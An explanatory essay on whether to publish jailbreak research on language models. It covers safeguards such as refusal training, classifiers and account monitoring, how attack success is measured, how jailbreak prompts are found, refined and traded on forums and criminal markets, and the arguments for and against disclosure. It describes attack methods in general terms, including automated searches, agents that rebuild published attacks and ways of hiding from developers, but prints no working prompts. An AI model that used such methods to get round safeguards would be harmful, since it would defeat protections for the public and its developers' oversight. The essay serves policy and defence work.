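# Dual-use risks of sharing and refining jailbreak techniques for language models

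## What jailbreaks are and why research on them is dual-use

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model to get help that its developer meant to block. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the Claude and GPT models, want those models to explain chemistry to a student but not to help someone build a chemical weapon. Their measures against misuse are called safeguards, and include training, filters, account monitoring and limits on access. Some people who look for ways around safeguards are criminals or hobbyists, but many do it for a living. Developers, universities and specialist firms attack models on purpose to find the weak points first, which is called red-teaming.

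Jailbreak research is dual-use because developers can learn what to fix, and attackers what to try, from the same write-up. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) call such work "inherently dual-use" and withhold the prompts they used in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a test of how well models withstand known jailbreaks. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how much to publish. The answer depends a good deal on which protections a jailbreak gets past and how much of the technique the publication reveals.

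### How developers protect a deployed model

The first layer of protection is in the model itself. In refusal training, the developer teaches the model to decline harmful requests, including disguised ones. To get past this training, an attacker has to put a request in a form that the model understands but does not refuse. That has become much harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for a fixed set of hostile prompts, with every other protection switched off. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 98.2% of the prompts in the severe biological category and 91.5% of those about cyberattacks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 10.3% and 59.0%. The comparison is somewhat biased in Astra's favor, because OpenAI generated the prompts with AI attackers instructed to break its earlier models. However, half of the prompts came from an attacker that had played no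 part in producing Astra's training data.

A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. OpenAI runs a fast classifier over every conversation and passes whatever it flags to a slower model, which checks the content against a list of threats and can block the answer. Getting past a classifier differs from getting past refusal training because the exchange has to look harmless to the classifier while the main model still understands it and answers usefully. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first such system cut the share of successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also used 23.7% more computing power and made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless questions; a newer design adds only about 1% to the computing power needed. Some jailbreaks also made the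 model less capable, lowering its score on a test of PhD-level science from 74% to as low as 32%. Other techniques lowered the score less, and Anthropic finds that variation worrying.

Setting a classifier's threshold takes judgement. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about a model launched that June, describes a "safety margin" in which the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably innocent, so that a dangerous request has to look very clearly safe to get through. As a result, programmers doing ordinary security work have some of their requests refused.

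OpenAI also monitors accounts over time, and may review an account, move it to a stricter setting or ban it when it crosses a risk threshold. Someone who gets past the classifier once therefore still has to avoid attention for as long as the project lasts. This matters especially in biology, where OpenAI expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, and worries less about a single answer that slips through.

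Developers keep some abilities from the general public altogether. At first, only a small group of testers responsible for protecting critical infrastructure had full use of Astra's cybersecurity skills (Fortune, 2026). When asked to write proof-of-concept exploits (code showing that an attacker could use a given software flaw), Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks under standard access and 92% under OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. An attacker can try to get past such limits by stealing a vetted user's account or by jailbreaking the public version, which may be the same underlying model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, describes a single model in two forms, with additional safeguards on the one for general use.

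Developers stack these layers because none is reliable alone, a strategy known as defence in depth. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that sophisticated attackers succeeded around half the time when they had ten attempts. Models have improved since then, but Anthropic still thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely jailbreak-proof.

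Much of this protection is lost with an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download. A downloaded copy keeps its refusal training, but the classifiers, monitoring and access limits on the developer's servers don't apply to it. The developer also cannot repair copies already in use.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks, and how researchers count success

Jailbreaks differ in how much they unblock. A narrow jailbreak unblocks only a specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of harmful requests without the attacker having to redesign it for each. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model built on deep learning, and aims to make finding one slow and expensive. Anthropic also recognises a minor kind, in which a prompt gets past the classifier but obtains only help that the classifier blocks as a safety margin and that is very probably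 benign.

People disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker who claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after its launch. Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. Much of the disagreement in such cases is about uplift, meaning what an attacker can do with the jailbroken model that other available tools don't allow.

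The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers when the jailbreak is used. This figure means little without the rate for the same requests asked plainly. Maple and colleagues gave eight open-weight models 264 harmful requests, first plainly and then using known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, so the jailbreaks accounted for 7.57 percentage points.

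Success rates from different studies are often not comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much they depend on the number of tries. If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer each time someone sends it, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The number 392 comes from a published comparison of two methods, in which one scored 89% and the other 31%. TheLLM answered each request 392 times for the first method, which counted a success if the most promising answer was harmful, while the second method was allowed one answer per request.

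The judge that decides which answers count as harmful, usually another AI model, is a further source of error. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have the same true jailbreak rate, 50%, but measured rates of 60% and 46%, even though the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Maple and colleagues checked their own automated judge against human labels and found that it flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones. A reader who sees a 90% success rate in an abstract therefore knows rather little about what an attacker could do on a first attempt.

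### What "sharing a jailbreak" can mean

People who argue about sharing jailbreaks are often talking about different acts. There are at least five, and the skill needed to misuse the result varies widely among them.

| What someone shares | Who can use it | What the user still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that a jailbreak exists | Customers and developers, as a warning; expert attackers, as a sign that a search may pay off | The whole technique |
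| Its broad class, such as role-play | Developers and experienced attackers, who now know where to look | A feel for how models behave, and a good deal of trial and error |
| An explanation of why it works | Researchers and capable attackers, who can adapt the idea to other models | The ability to turn an idea into a working attack |
| Code that generates attacks | Anyone who can run research software, and in large batches | Ordinary programming skill and some computing |
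| A ready prompt | Anyone with access to the model | Almost nothing, until the safeguards change |

The ordering follows an argument about AI research in general. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that a strong insight matters most to highly capable readers who could not quite have reached it themselves. Code matters more to less capable readers, since an expert could rebuild it from the paper. Their least capable reader is the "script kiddie", hacker slang for a novice who runs other people's attack code. A ready-made jailbreak prompt lets the same kind of novice attack a language model.

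In a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, Anthropic distinguishes skill with language models from expertise in the subject of the attack. A prompt that works on the first attempt removes the need for skill with language models, but its user may still lack the expertise to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. The user also has to act on the answer.

Many researchers describe their attacks in general terms and withhold the exact prompts. Maple and colleagues publish their categories of attack, pooled results and scoring rules, but share the prompts, templates and code only with authorised auditors and trusted researchers. They treat each disclosure as irreversible because nobody can take back a published result. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards hold up over long conversations, names the broad classes of attack that succeeded but omits the wording, on the ground that exact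 templates would help attackers more than they would help research. Researchers can request the full material.

Researchers differ on whether to release code and prompts that could be misused. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) covers 54 papers on a related subject, AI agents that carry out hacking. Half of the papers released source code or prompts. Those papers were more likely to acknowledge the material's dual-use character (70%) than the papers that withheld it (44%).

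The difference between explaining a technique and releasing code for it is also shrinking. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) and *Paper2Skill* (2026) both present systems that turn published jailbreak papers into reusable testing tools, and both acknowledge that this may lower the barrier to misuse. Researchers who publish a full explanation but withhold the code may therefore be limiting misuse less than they think.

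### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, wrote their paper after a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages during 2019 because it feared misuse. OpenAI and its critics had both borrowed arguments from software security, and Shevlane and Dafoe thought they had done so too hastily. They set out what someone would need to know to judge whether publishing a piece of research helps people who want to misuse a technology more than it helps people trying to prevent misuse.

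How much publishing a jailbreak helps attackers depends largely on whether they would have learned it anyway. They might find it themselves, which security researchers call independent rediscovery, or get it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers, such as state agencies, since many others have less talent and computing power. They also reject the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. They argue that researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. Similarly, publication does little to help a company defend itself if it already knew about the jailbreak.

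Attackers must also be able to apply what they read. Some publications contain everything an attack requires, while others are useless without money, equipment or further know-how. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to have discovered it. That zone includes almost everybody when the publication is a ready-made prompt, and it extends to more highly skilled people when the publication contains an insight that only a handful of scientists could have had.

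Defenders can also use this knowledge. Publication may bring more people to work on the problem, but that helps only if an effective fix exists and is practical to deploy widely. A superficial flaw is easier to fix than one fundamental to the system, and a fix is easier to deploy when one company can apply it centrally than when millions of people have to adopt it.

By these standards, the case for publishing software flaws is strong, at least under coordinated disclosure, where the finder reports the flaw privately first and publishes after a repair or an agreed delay. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch fixes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. New flaws turn up constantly, so attackers may well find them on their own.

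In other fields, published weaknesses can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. He conceded that there was no simple and complete fix short of giving up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Biology has a more serious version of the same problem, as in the dispute over gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous.

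Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to be harder to defend than software. AI systems can imitate people, so their misuse often exploits ordinary social habits that nobody can patch. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone, exploiting the fact that people recognize each other by voice. Automatic detection is at best a partial solution, because attackers can train their systems to evade a detector, and screening every telephone call would be expensive and intrusive. Defenders also don't always need help from published research, because they are often large technology companies with their own research staffs and are the most likely to make the discovery themselves.

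They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They did not consider the other benefits of open science, so even a clear loss of security would not by itself settle whether to publish.

This account only partly fits jailbreaks. Shevlane and Dafoe had in mind fake text and cloned voices, which do their harm out in society. A jailbreak attacks a digital product, and if that product runs on its maker's servers, the maker can change it for everyone at once. In June 2026, within weeks of Amazon researchers finding a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. This resembles an ordinary software patch, except that the classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before and was built against one reported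 technique, in a kind of system that Anthropic does not expect ever to make fully robust. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can keep running it unrepaired indefinitely.

How far the pessimism of 2020 applies to jailbreaks therefore depends on whether attackers would have had the techniques anyway, whether they use what researchers publish, and whether developers use published research to make repairs that work. The later sections on evidence cover these factual questions one by one.

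## How jailbreak techniques are found, refined and passed on

Whether attackers would learn a technique if nobody published it depends partly on where techniques come from and how they spread. Researchers have mainly studied posts that outsiders can read, and there is much less evidence about private chats, company programmes and face-to-face teaching.

### Discovery

The oldest way to find a jailbreak is to experiment by hand. Someone sends a request, reads the refusal, tries another approach and keeps whatever works. This takes patience and a feel for how models respond, but no programming, and anyone with access to a chatbot can do it. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) reports that some users of criminal forums regard jailbreaking as a kind of social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up information or access.

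Programs can automate the trial and error. A typical search program produces many candidate prompts, scores the model's answers and builds the next batch from the most promising prompts. Some programs use a second language model to write the candidates. Others need the target's internal calculations, which outsiders have only for open-weight models, so a researcher must then check whether the resulting prompts also work on closed models. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) excluded such automated searches from *JailbreaksOverTime*, their study of how jailbreaks changed during 2023, because they considered them less common than handwritten jailbreaks, expensive to run and too demanding for most attackers. AI coding tools have since made these searches less demanding.

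In the most recent approach, AI agents study earlier attack methods, write new ones, test them and repeat the process. In *Claudini* (2026), agents did much worse without a library of earlier methods, and they made most of their progress by recombining those methods. If this holds generally, a published method can help an attacker even after developers have blocked its original form, because an agent can still use parts of it. Publishing the method would then be riskier than its own success rate suggests. However, because a large library is already public, withholding the next paper could matter a great deal if it contains a new idea but hardly at all if it only varies an old one. Developers can also run the same kind of agent against their own models.

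Agents don't always need the code for earlier methods. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, agents turned 30 papers into working attacks whose success rates differed from the published figures by an average of 0.26 percentage points. Higher and lower results cancel out in this average, so individual attacks may have differed by more.

According to earlier work on cybercrime in general, cited by Hughes and colleagues, new classes of attack rarely if ever come from criminals. They come mostly from universities, security companies and government agencies, while criminals are good at adapting what others have made. Jailbreaking may be a partial exception because it has been so cheap to try, and hobbyists found many of the early techniques without any research budget.

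### Refinement

A newly found jailbreak often works only for some requests, or only some of the time. Other people then test it, reword it, combine it with techniques they already know and try it on newer models. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) followed this process over the first year after ChatGPT's release. They collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in two open datasets. They counted 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, relying mainly on labels from the platforms' users. Three people independently checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly about which were jailbreaks.

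Shen and colleagues then compared the wording of all 1,405 prompts and grouped similar ones into 131 families. More than 90% of the families had fewer than nine members. On average, these small families lasted 42 days and had two accounts sharing them, while the larger ones lasted 208 days and had 24 accounts sharing them across seven sources. The researchers suspect that effectiveness explains the difference, because users pass on prompts that work and write their own versions of them. Comments under the posts were mostly about whether the prompts worked.

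Most contributors were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days, and the most active of these posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days. Its owner began with GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and quickly moved on to GPT-4 and Google's Bard when those appeared. Contributors also seem to have reacted to OpenAI's updates, since the average jailbreak was longest in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released better-protected versions of ChatGPT.

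Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the 11 largest families with 390 questions that OpenAI's rules did not allow. Five prompts had attack success rates above 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days. Prompts written for ChatGPT often worked on other companies' models too. Some of the questions concerned malware, but others asked for legal advice or help with political lobbying, and the models answered many of the milder ones without any jailbreak.

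OpenAI's November 2023 update reduced the success rate to below 10% for 71% of the prompts. The most effective ones still worked about 48% of the time, and light rewording raised that to as much as 86%. So at that time, a person could often get around a fix by editing an old prompt, without a new idea.

Piet and colleagues studied the same period, partly with the same data. They used archived copies of a now-defunct public website where people uploaded jailbreaks and voted on whether they worked. Users could change their votes at any time, so the ranking gave some indication of which prompts still succeeded. The researchers added jailbreaks from Shen's collection and ordinary conversations from another source, then trained a detector on the first month of data. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. In a related test, retraining the detector every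 week on its own labels, with no new human labels, cut the share it missed from 4% to 0.3%.

Such retraining can work only if new jailbreaks resemble old ones closely enough for the detector to recognize most of them, so the result suggests that people in 2023 were mainly modifying known techniques. The result may overstate how common this was, because Piet and colleagues sampled prompts from the website in proportion to their votes, which gave a lot of weight to prompts that had long been popular. They also warn that such retraining fails against an entirely new attack.

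Reusing old material has since become harder. For *PrompTrend* (2025), Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues gathered 198 prompts from online communities between January and May 2025, altered each in 71 ways and tried the results on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. About 2% of the attempts produced clearly harmful content, ranging from 0.6% on GPT-4.5 to 4.1% on Claude 4 Sonnet, and success on one model carried over to others only to a limited extent. Most of the prompts might still have worked in some version, because a prompt that succeeded in just one of its 71 versions would have a success rate of 1.4%. Another 45% of the answers were ambiguous, and the study's counts of prompts and tests don't fully agree, so its figures are only a rough guide.

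Hughes and colleagues have the most recent evidence, though it comes from forum users' posts rather than tests. They searched a Cambridge University archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. Their first sample, which ends in December 2025, contained 97,895 threads that mentioned AI, and they read about 3,200 of these closely. They later extended the data to July 2026. Users described early successes with jailbreaking, but after late 2024 they grew frustrated and complained that working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted between a few days and a week. Jailbreaking was still a major topic in 2026, but the techniques had become more elaborate as companies blocked the simpler ones.

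Many users turned instead to well-established jailbreaks for open-weight models, which were reliable because no update can block them. However, those models were slower and less capable, and they needed expensive hardware. Hughes and colleagues take all this as good evidence that safeguards make large-scale misuse by beginners harder. Their data can't support the same conclusion about skilled groups, because these groups have less reason to discuss their methods on a forum.

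### Channels, and what each one releases

Academic papers usually explain a technique and report how often it succeeded, and some also come with code. *Claudini*, for example, came with all the attacks its agents had discovered and the code for evaluating them. Its researchers want automated attacks of this kind to become the minimum test for any new defence, and the released code makes such testing easier. Releases like this are not always labelled as attacks, and one research tool turned out to work as a jailbreak.

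Researchers who publish a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, may release only the harmful requests and scoring rules, or the jailbreaks as well. Maple and colleagues withhold their jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues published their dataset of 3,900 jailbreak samples and the code, arguing that the techniques were already public. That is a reasonable defence, particularly for prompts from 2023. But they had also removed duplicates, corrected labels and completed prompts that lacked a harmful request, so their dataset is cleaner than what the forums offered. Publishing jailbreaks that are already public can therefore make them easier to use, which might matter more for newer ones.

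Social media and chat communities mostly share ready-made prompts, often with comments on how well they work. In Shen's data, jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later. From September 2023, the websites contributed more than 75% of the jailbreaks each month. Some users had begun to package a prompt with a model, so visitors could use the jailbroken chatbot without handling the prompt.

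Some members of these communities wanted to limit who saw their prompts. One family of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to get to Reddit. In the discussions, Shen and colleagues found members explicitly asking one another to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. Discord servers can require an invitation, so members can share a technique with a few hundred or a few thousand people while making it harder for the developer to notice. Other jailbreakers seek publicity, such as the pseudonymous Pliny the Liberator, who openly posts jailbreaks of new models.

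In 2025 Discord was still the largest source of the prompts Gasmi and colleagues found, with 43%, followed by Reddit with 31%, the code-sharing site GitHub with 18% and security forums with 8%. These shares partly reflect where the researchers chose to look. Reddit's share has probably shrunk since then. Its forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it and more than 229,000 when Reddit banned it in December 2025 (PiunikaWeb, 2025). At the same time, the social network X was changing its rules to make jailbreaking punishable. Banning a forum makes ready-made prompts harder for casual users to find, but it also closes a place where developers could read about new jailbreaks for free. Some of the members may have moved to invitation-only groups where no outsiders are watching.

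Company bounty programmes pay people to report jailbreaks, usually under rules that restrict what they can publish. As a result, the public learns little or nothing about techniques that developers receive in full. The restrictions also make these programmes hard to study, since outsiders can't compare the number of techniques reported privately with the number that circulate openly.

Criminal markets mostly sell access to a jailbroken model rather than the technique itself. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd, August 2026) describes a subscription chatbot that its operators advertise to cybercriminals on the open web, with five price levels and payment in cryptocurrency. Security researchers found that it was reselling jailbroken access to xAI's Grok. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, July 2026) reports that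 a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. Customers of such services don't need to know anything about jailbreaking. Sellers have good reason to keep the technique secret, because a leak would help competitors and might let the model's developer block it.

An advertisement is weak evidence that a seller has a working jailbreak. Until late 2024, sellers regularly promoted chatbots "for hackers" on the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, but the researchers found no significant evidence of buyers using them successfully. People who said they had developed one of the best-known products admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot and that anyone could get the same results with a well-known jailbreak. In 2026 Hughes and colleagues saw an increase in outright fraud, including sellers who took money for access to Claude that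 they did not have. The researchers suggest tracking the prices of services that make fake nude images as an indirect measure of how well safeguards work. Presumably, fewer people would pay for these services if models became easier to misuse directly.

Some sellers avoid jailbreaking by offering uncensored models, which are open-weight models without the usual refusals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) covers 16,106 listings from three underground forums, 32 of which concerned such models. About 20 of these promoted a finished application, and in the rest experienced users explained how to set one up at home. The true number is probably higher, because the search relied on the names of known models and would miss sellers who did not reveal which model their product used. These offers make the secrecy of any particular jailbreak less important for buyers who can accept a less capable model.

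People also teach jailbreaking in person, at security workshops and inside companies' red teams, and there is some evidence that terrorist groups train people to use AI. This teaching can pass on judgement that a written prompt leaves out, such as how to interpret a refusal and what to try next. A student with that judgement can look for a new jailbreak when an update blocks the old one. Hughes and colleagues found that newcomers to hacking value a community's social connections and shared identity as much as the knowledge they gain there, so written guides are unlikely to replace personal contact entirely. In-person teaching also leaves no posts for researchers to count, and rules about publication barely affect it.

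## The case for publishing openly

Researchers who publish a jailbreak usually defend the decision in an ethics statement. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) has one of the fuller statements. The researchers trained an AI model to write jailbreaks for other models, and chose to release the code and the trained models without restrictions. They argue that this adds little risk, makes tests of safeguards more reliable and raises awareness of how fragile models are. Other researchers add that capable attackers would find the same techniques anyway.

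Ethics statements are brief, and the people who write them have an interest in publishing. The statements often leave out premises, and much of the disagreement is about those premises.

### What attackers already have or would soon find

An attacker needs only one jailbreak that works, and many are already public. If a new paper adds little to what attackers can already find, it does little harm, and even a modest benefit to research justifies it. Limbach and colleagues believe that their work "only provides marginal risk over existing jailbreaks for practical applications". *ADVERSA* was published without first warning Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on the grounds that the classes of jailbreak in the study were already well known.

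One more jailbreak adds less when many others still work. 0DIN, a security company, tests new models against a catalogue of jailbreaks that have worked before. Across three Claude models, the number that still worked fell from 130 to 91 and then to 11 for Fable 5, though 0DIN expected to find more. One more jailbreak would increase a total of 130 by less than 1%, but a total of 11 by 9%. This argument for publishing therefore becomes weaker as safeguards improve.

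It is also awkward to claim both a large advance over earlier attacks and only a marginal increase in risk. Against an open-weight model specially trained to resist jailbreaks, the Munich attack succeeded on 62% of requests, while the earlier methods the researchers tried succeeded on at most 32%.

Supporters of open publication can reply that a better laboratory score doesn't necessarily help a criminal. These tests allowed up to 512 attempts per request, and a company that monitors its users may notice someone who tries that often. OpenAI suspended the team's account during early experiments, even though the team had been granted access for red-teaming. But the attack reached a success rate of 92.5% within 128 attempts on GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model with a content classifier. Human checks lowered that estimate, but it remained high. This argument is therefore stronger for companies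 that monitor their users closely than for those that don't.

A related argument is that secrecy achieves little because attackers will discover the same techniques themselves. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) presents an automated attack that worked against safeguards in commercial use. The researchers consider the attack's central idea so natural that "sophisticated attackers are likely already exploring similar approaches". If so, withholding the paper would mainly keep the idea from people who could defend against it.

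Readers cannot tell from the paper whether attackers were close behind. The prediction also covers only sophisticated attackers, whereas Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" consists of people who can use an idea they could not have discovered. The researchers dealt with this by withholding their code and attack prompts and leaving out significant details of the algorithm, so anyone who wants to use the paper must already be fairly skilled. This is a reasonable defense of publishing an idea, but it does not support publishing a tool. Withholding these materials is also less reassuring now that AI agents can rebuild attacks from published descriptions, as they did in *Jailbreak Foundry*.

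### Tests that other people can repeat

A safeguard that withstands weak attacks may fail against a strong one, so its developer needs strong attacks to test it. Safeguards also can't be compared fairly if each team tests its own with different attacks. Supporters of openness conclude that researchers should release attacks that others can run. Limbach and colleagues say that a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack gave image recognition researchers a reliable baseline, and that nothing equivalent exists yet for jailbreaks.

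One experiment combined a jailbreak-resistant model with a separate detector that blocks harmful requests and answers. None of the earlier attacks succeeded on more than 13% of requests, but the new one succeeded on 35%. Testing with only the earlier attacks would have made the system look considerably safer than it was.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. One member of the Munich team checked answers by hand and found that automated judges could overestimate an attack's success rate by up to 213%. Outsiders need the attack or its outputs to catch such mistakes. *REPRO* (2026), which presents another automated attack, therefore includes one complete example to show that the harmful answers were genuine.

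However, testing requires sharing the attack only with testers, a much smaller group than the public. Maple and colleagues reject "a default assumption of complete openness". They want researchers to consider whether a release merely documents a weakness or substantially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. They would also consider how severe the weakness is, how well the attack works on other models and whether anyone can fix the weakness. The *REPRO* team offers its full collection of attacks on request, but only to companies whose models it tested.

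Sharing attacks only on request is difficult because somebody has to decide who qualifies. An offer limited to companies excludes a graduate student working on a new defence. Approval can also be unreliable. After OpenAI suspended their account, Limbach and colleagues decided against testing Anthropic's models for similar reasons and used GLM instead. They needed access to models rather than attacks, but a system for sharing attacks would depend on similar approvals.

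Some researchers therefore publish material that others would restrict. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) reports notifying OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic in January 2026. It also provides a database of attack features and prompt templates, whose release it considers "essential for defenders". *Harmful Prompt Laundering* (2025) also expresses hope that publishing an attack method will help others build defences, while conceding that people could misuse its examples. An ethics statement can't establish whether defenders actually use such material to fix vulnerabilities.

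### Showing how weak safeguards are

Businesses and governments have to decide how far to rely on a model's safeguards. Developers know a great deal about their weaknesses but have a commercial interest in appearing safe, so independent researchers can give a more accurate account if they are free to publish. The main finding of the *Boundary Point* paper, for example, is that developers must look for suspicious patterns across many requests, because checking each exchange separately is not enough. The researchers wanted people who protect other kinds of AI systems to know this too.

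However, success rates, the models tested and a general description of the attack are enough to show policymakers that a safeguard is weak, so they don't need a working prompt. Maple and colleagues would allow researchers to publish all three.

Supporters of openness can reply that outsiders cannot check a claim made without evidence. When Anthropic denied that a hacker had really jailbroken Fable 5, most people could only choose whom to believe. But sometimes a third party can check the claim. *Boundary Point* tested models from two companies, and both reproduced the attack with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, so readers have good reason to believe the result without seeing the attack prompts.

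Publication can also put pressure on companies that neglect private reports. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes two messages to Anthropic's user-safety address that received no meaningful feedback. The team then contacted individual Anthropic researchers, one of whom agreed to pass on the findings. OpenAI's support staff thanked the team and forwarded its report. In iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report from December, a researcher says that Anthropic doesn't answer emails about a jailbreak that still works. In *The Summer of Johann* (August 2025), the programmer Simon Willison found that companies had left "an alarming number" of privately reported prompt injection flaws unfixed. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads.

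Slow replies are also an argument for better reporting channels. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) agree that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to companies. They add that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and they want a system modelled on coordinated disclosure in computer security.

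### Learning before models can do more harm

A jailbreak can do more harm as the model behind it becomes more capable, and good defences take time to develop. It therefore seems that researchers should find and publish weaknesses early, while mistakes still do relatively little harm. Few papers state this argument in full. Limbach and colleagues come close when they say that raising awareness is "at this point in time more helpful" than withholding research like theirs. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, argue that defenders need to understand even attacks "that have not yet matured but plausibly will".

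Alotaibi and Ahmed's survey covers attacks that use diffusion models, which produce images or text by gradually removing noise. Only four of its 50 papers describe such attacks on text or language models, compared with 18 on image classifiers. Alotaibi and Ahmed think some of the image techniques could be adapted, so defenders of language models can study an attack on images before anyone uses it against those models.

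*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) tested Mamba, an alternative to the Transformer design that most language models use. It found that short phrases could make Mamba models lose information they had read earlier, which in a real product might include security restrictions. It also identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that closely tracked the failure and might help someone build a defence. The attack is not itself a jailbreak, but companies can take it into account before they adopt Mamba. The researchers released all their code and data.

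However, publication is permanent, and attackers can reuse a published method against later models or combine it with other methods, as the agents in *Claudini* did. Alotaibi and Ahmed finish with open questions and concrete experimental designs, which could guide attackers as well as defenders. Researchers can also repeat the "at this point in time" justification every year. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that malicious people are already abusing the most advanced models, so the consequences of mistakes may no longer be small.

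Supporters of open publication can argue that waiting doesn't remove a weakness, and that someone may find it later in a more dangerous model. This is a good reason to do the research early, but a weaker reason to publish every detail, because a private report would inform the developer just as soon. Other developers would have to wait, which matters if their models share the weakness.

### What advocates of openness still hold back

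Even researchers who defend publication usually withhold something.

| Paper | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Limbach and colleagues | Code and trained attack models | Collections of ready prompts and harmful answers |
| *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* | The central idea and results | Code, attack prompts and significant details of the algorithm |
| *REPRO* | General patterns and one complete example | The full collection, except from companies whose models the team tested |
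| *ADVERSA* | Broad classes of attack | Exact wording, except from researchers who request it |

Limbach and colleagues withhold ready-made prompts "since using them requires no technical skill or compute", whereas running their code takes some of both. But the models they release are built to write such prompts. In the test on GLM, an attack model trained only on a freely available Qwen model did slightly better than one trained on GLM itself, so some users could skip the training. Withholding the prompts probably stops casual users, but it does much less to stop someone who can run research software.

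*ADVERSA* withholds the wording of its attacks, even though it treats this class of attack as so familiar that companies need no warning. The two decisions can be consistent, because tested wording saves a novice the trial and error. Publishing a well-known idea may be harmless even when publishing a polished version of it is not, which limits the argument that publishing known techniques adds little risk.

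Researchers who recognize the danger don't always take precautions. *Recognition Without Mitigation*, the review of papers on AI hacking agents, looked for specific measures such as reporting a vulnerability, limiting access or giving defenders tailored advice. Only four of the 27 papers that released code or prompts included any, as did four of the 27 that withheld them. The *REPRO* researchers are at least open to changing their policy, which they call "an ongoing judgment rather than a settled one".

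### Pliny the Liberator

Pliny the Liberator, who openly posts jailbreaks soon after new models come out, makes a simpler case: information should be free.

Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained the larger one for misuse in biology and hacking to see how dangerous it could become, and concluded that it stayed below the high-risk threshold. Dataconomy (2025) reports that Pliny announced a jailbreak on the first day and claimed to have obtained answers about drugs, weapons and malware. OpenAI was running a $500,000 red-teaming challenge at the time, but Pliny posted publicly instead of reporting the jailbreak privately. OpenAI could not have repaired copies already downloaded, but it could have used a private report to improve its next model.

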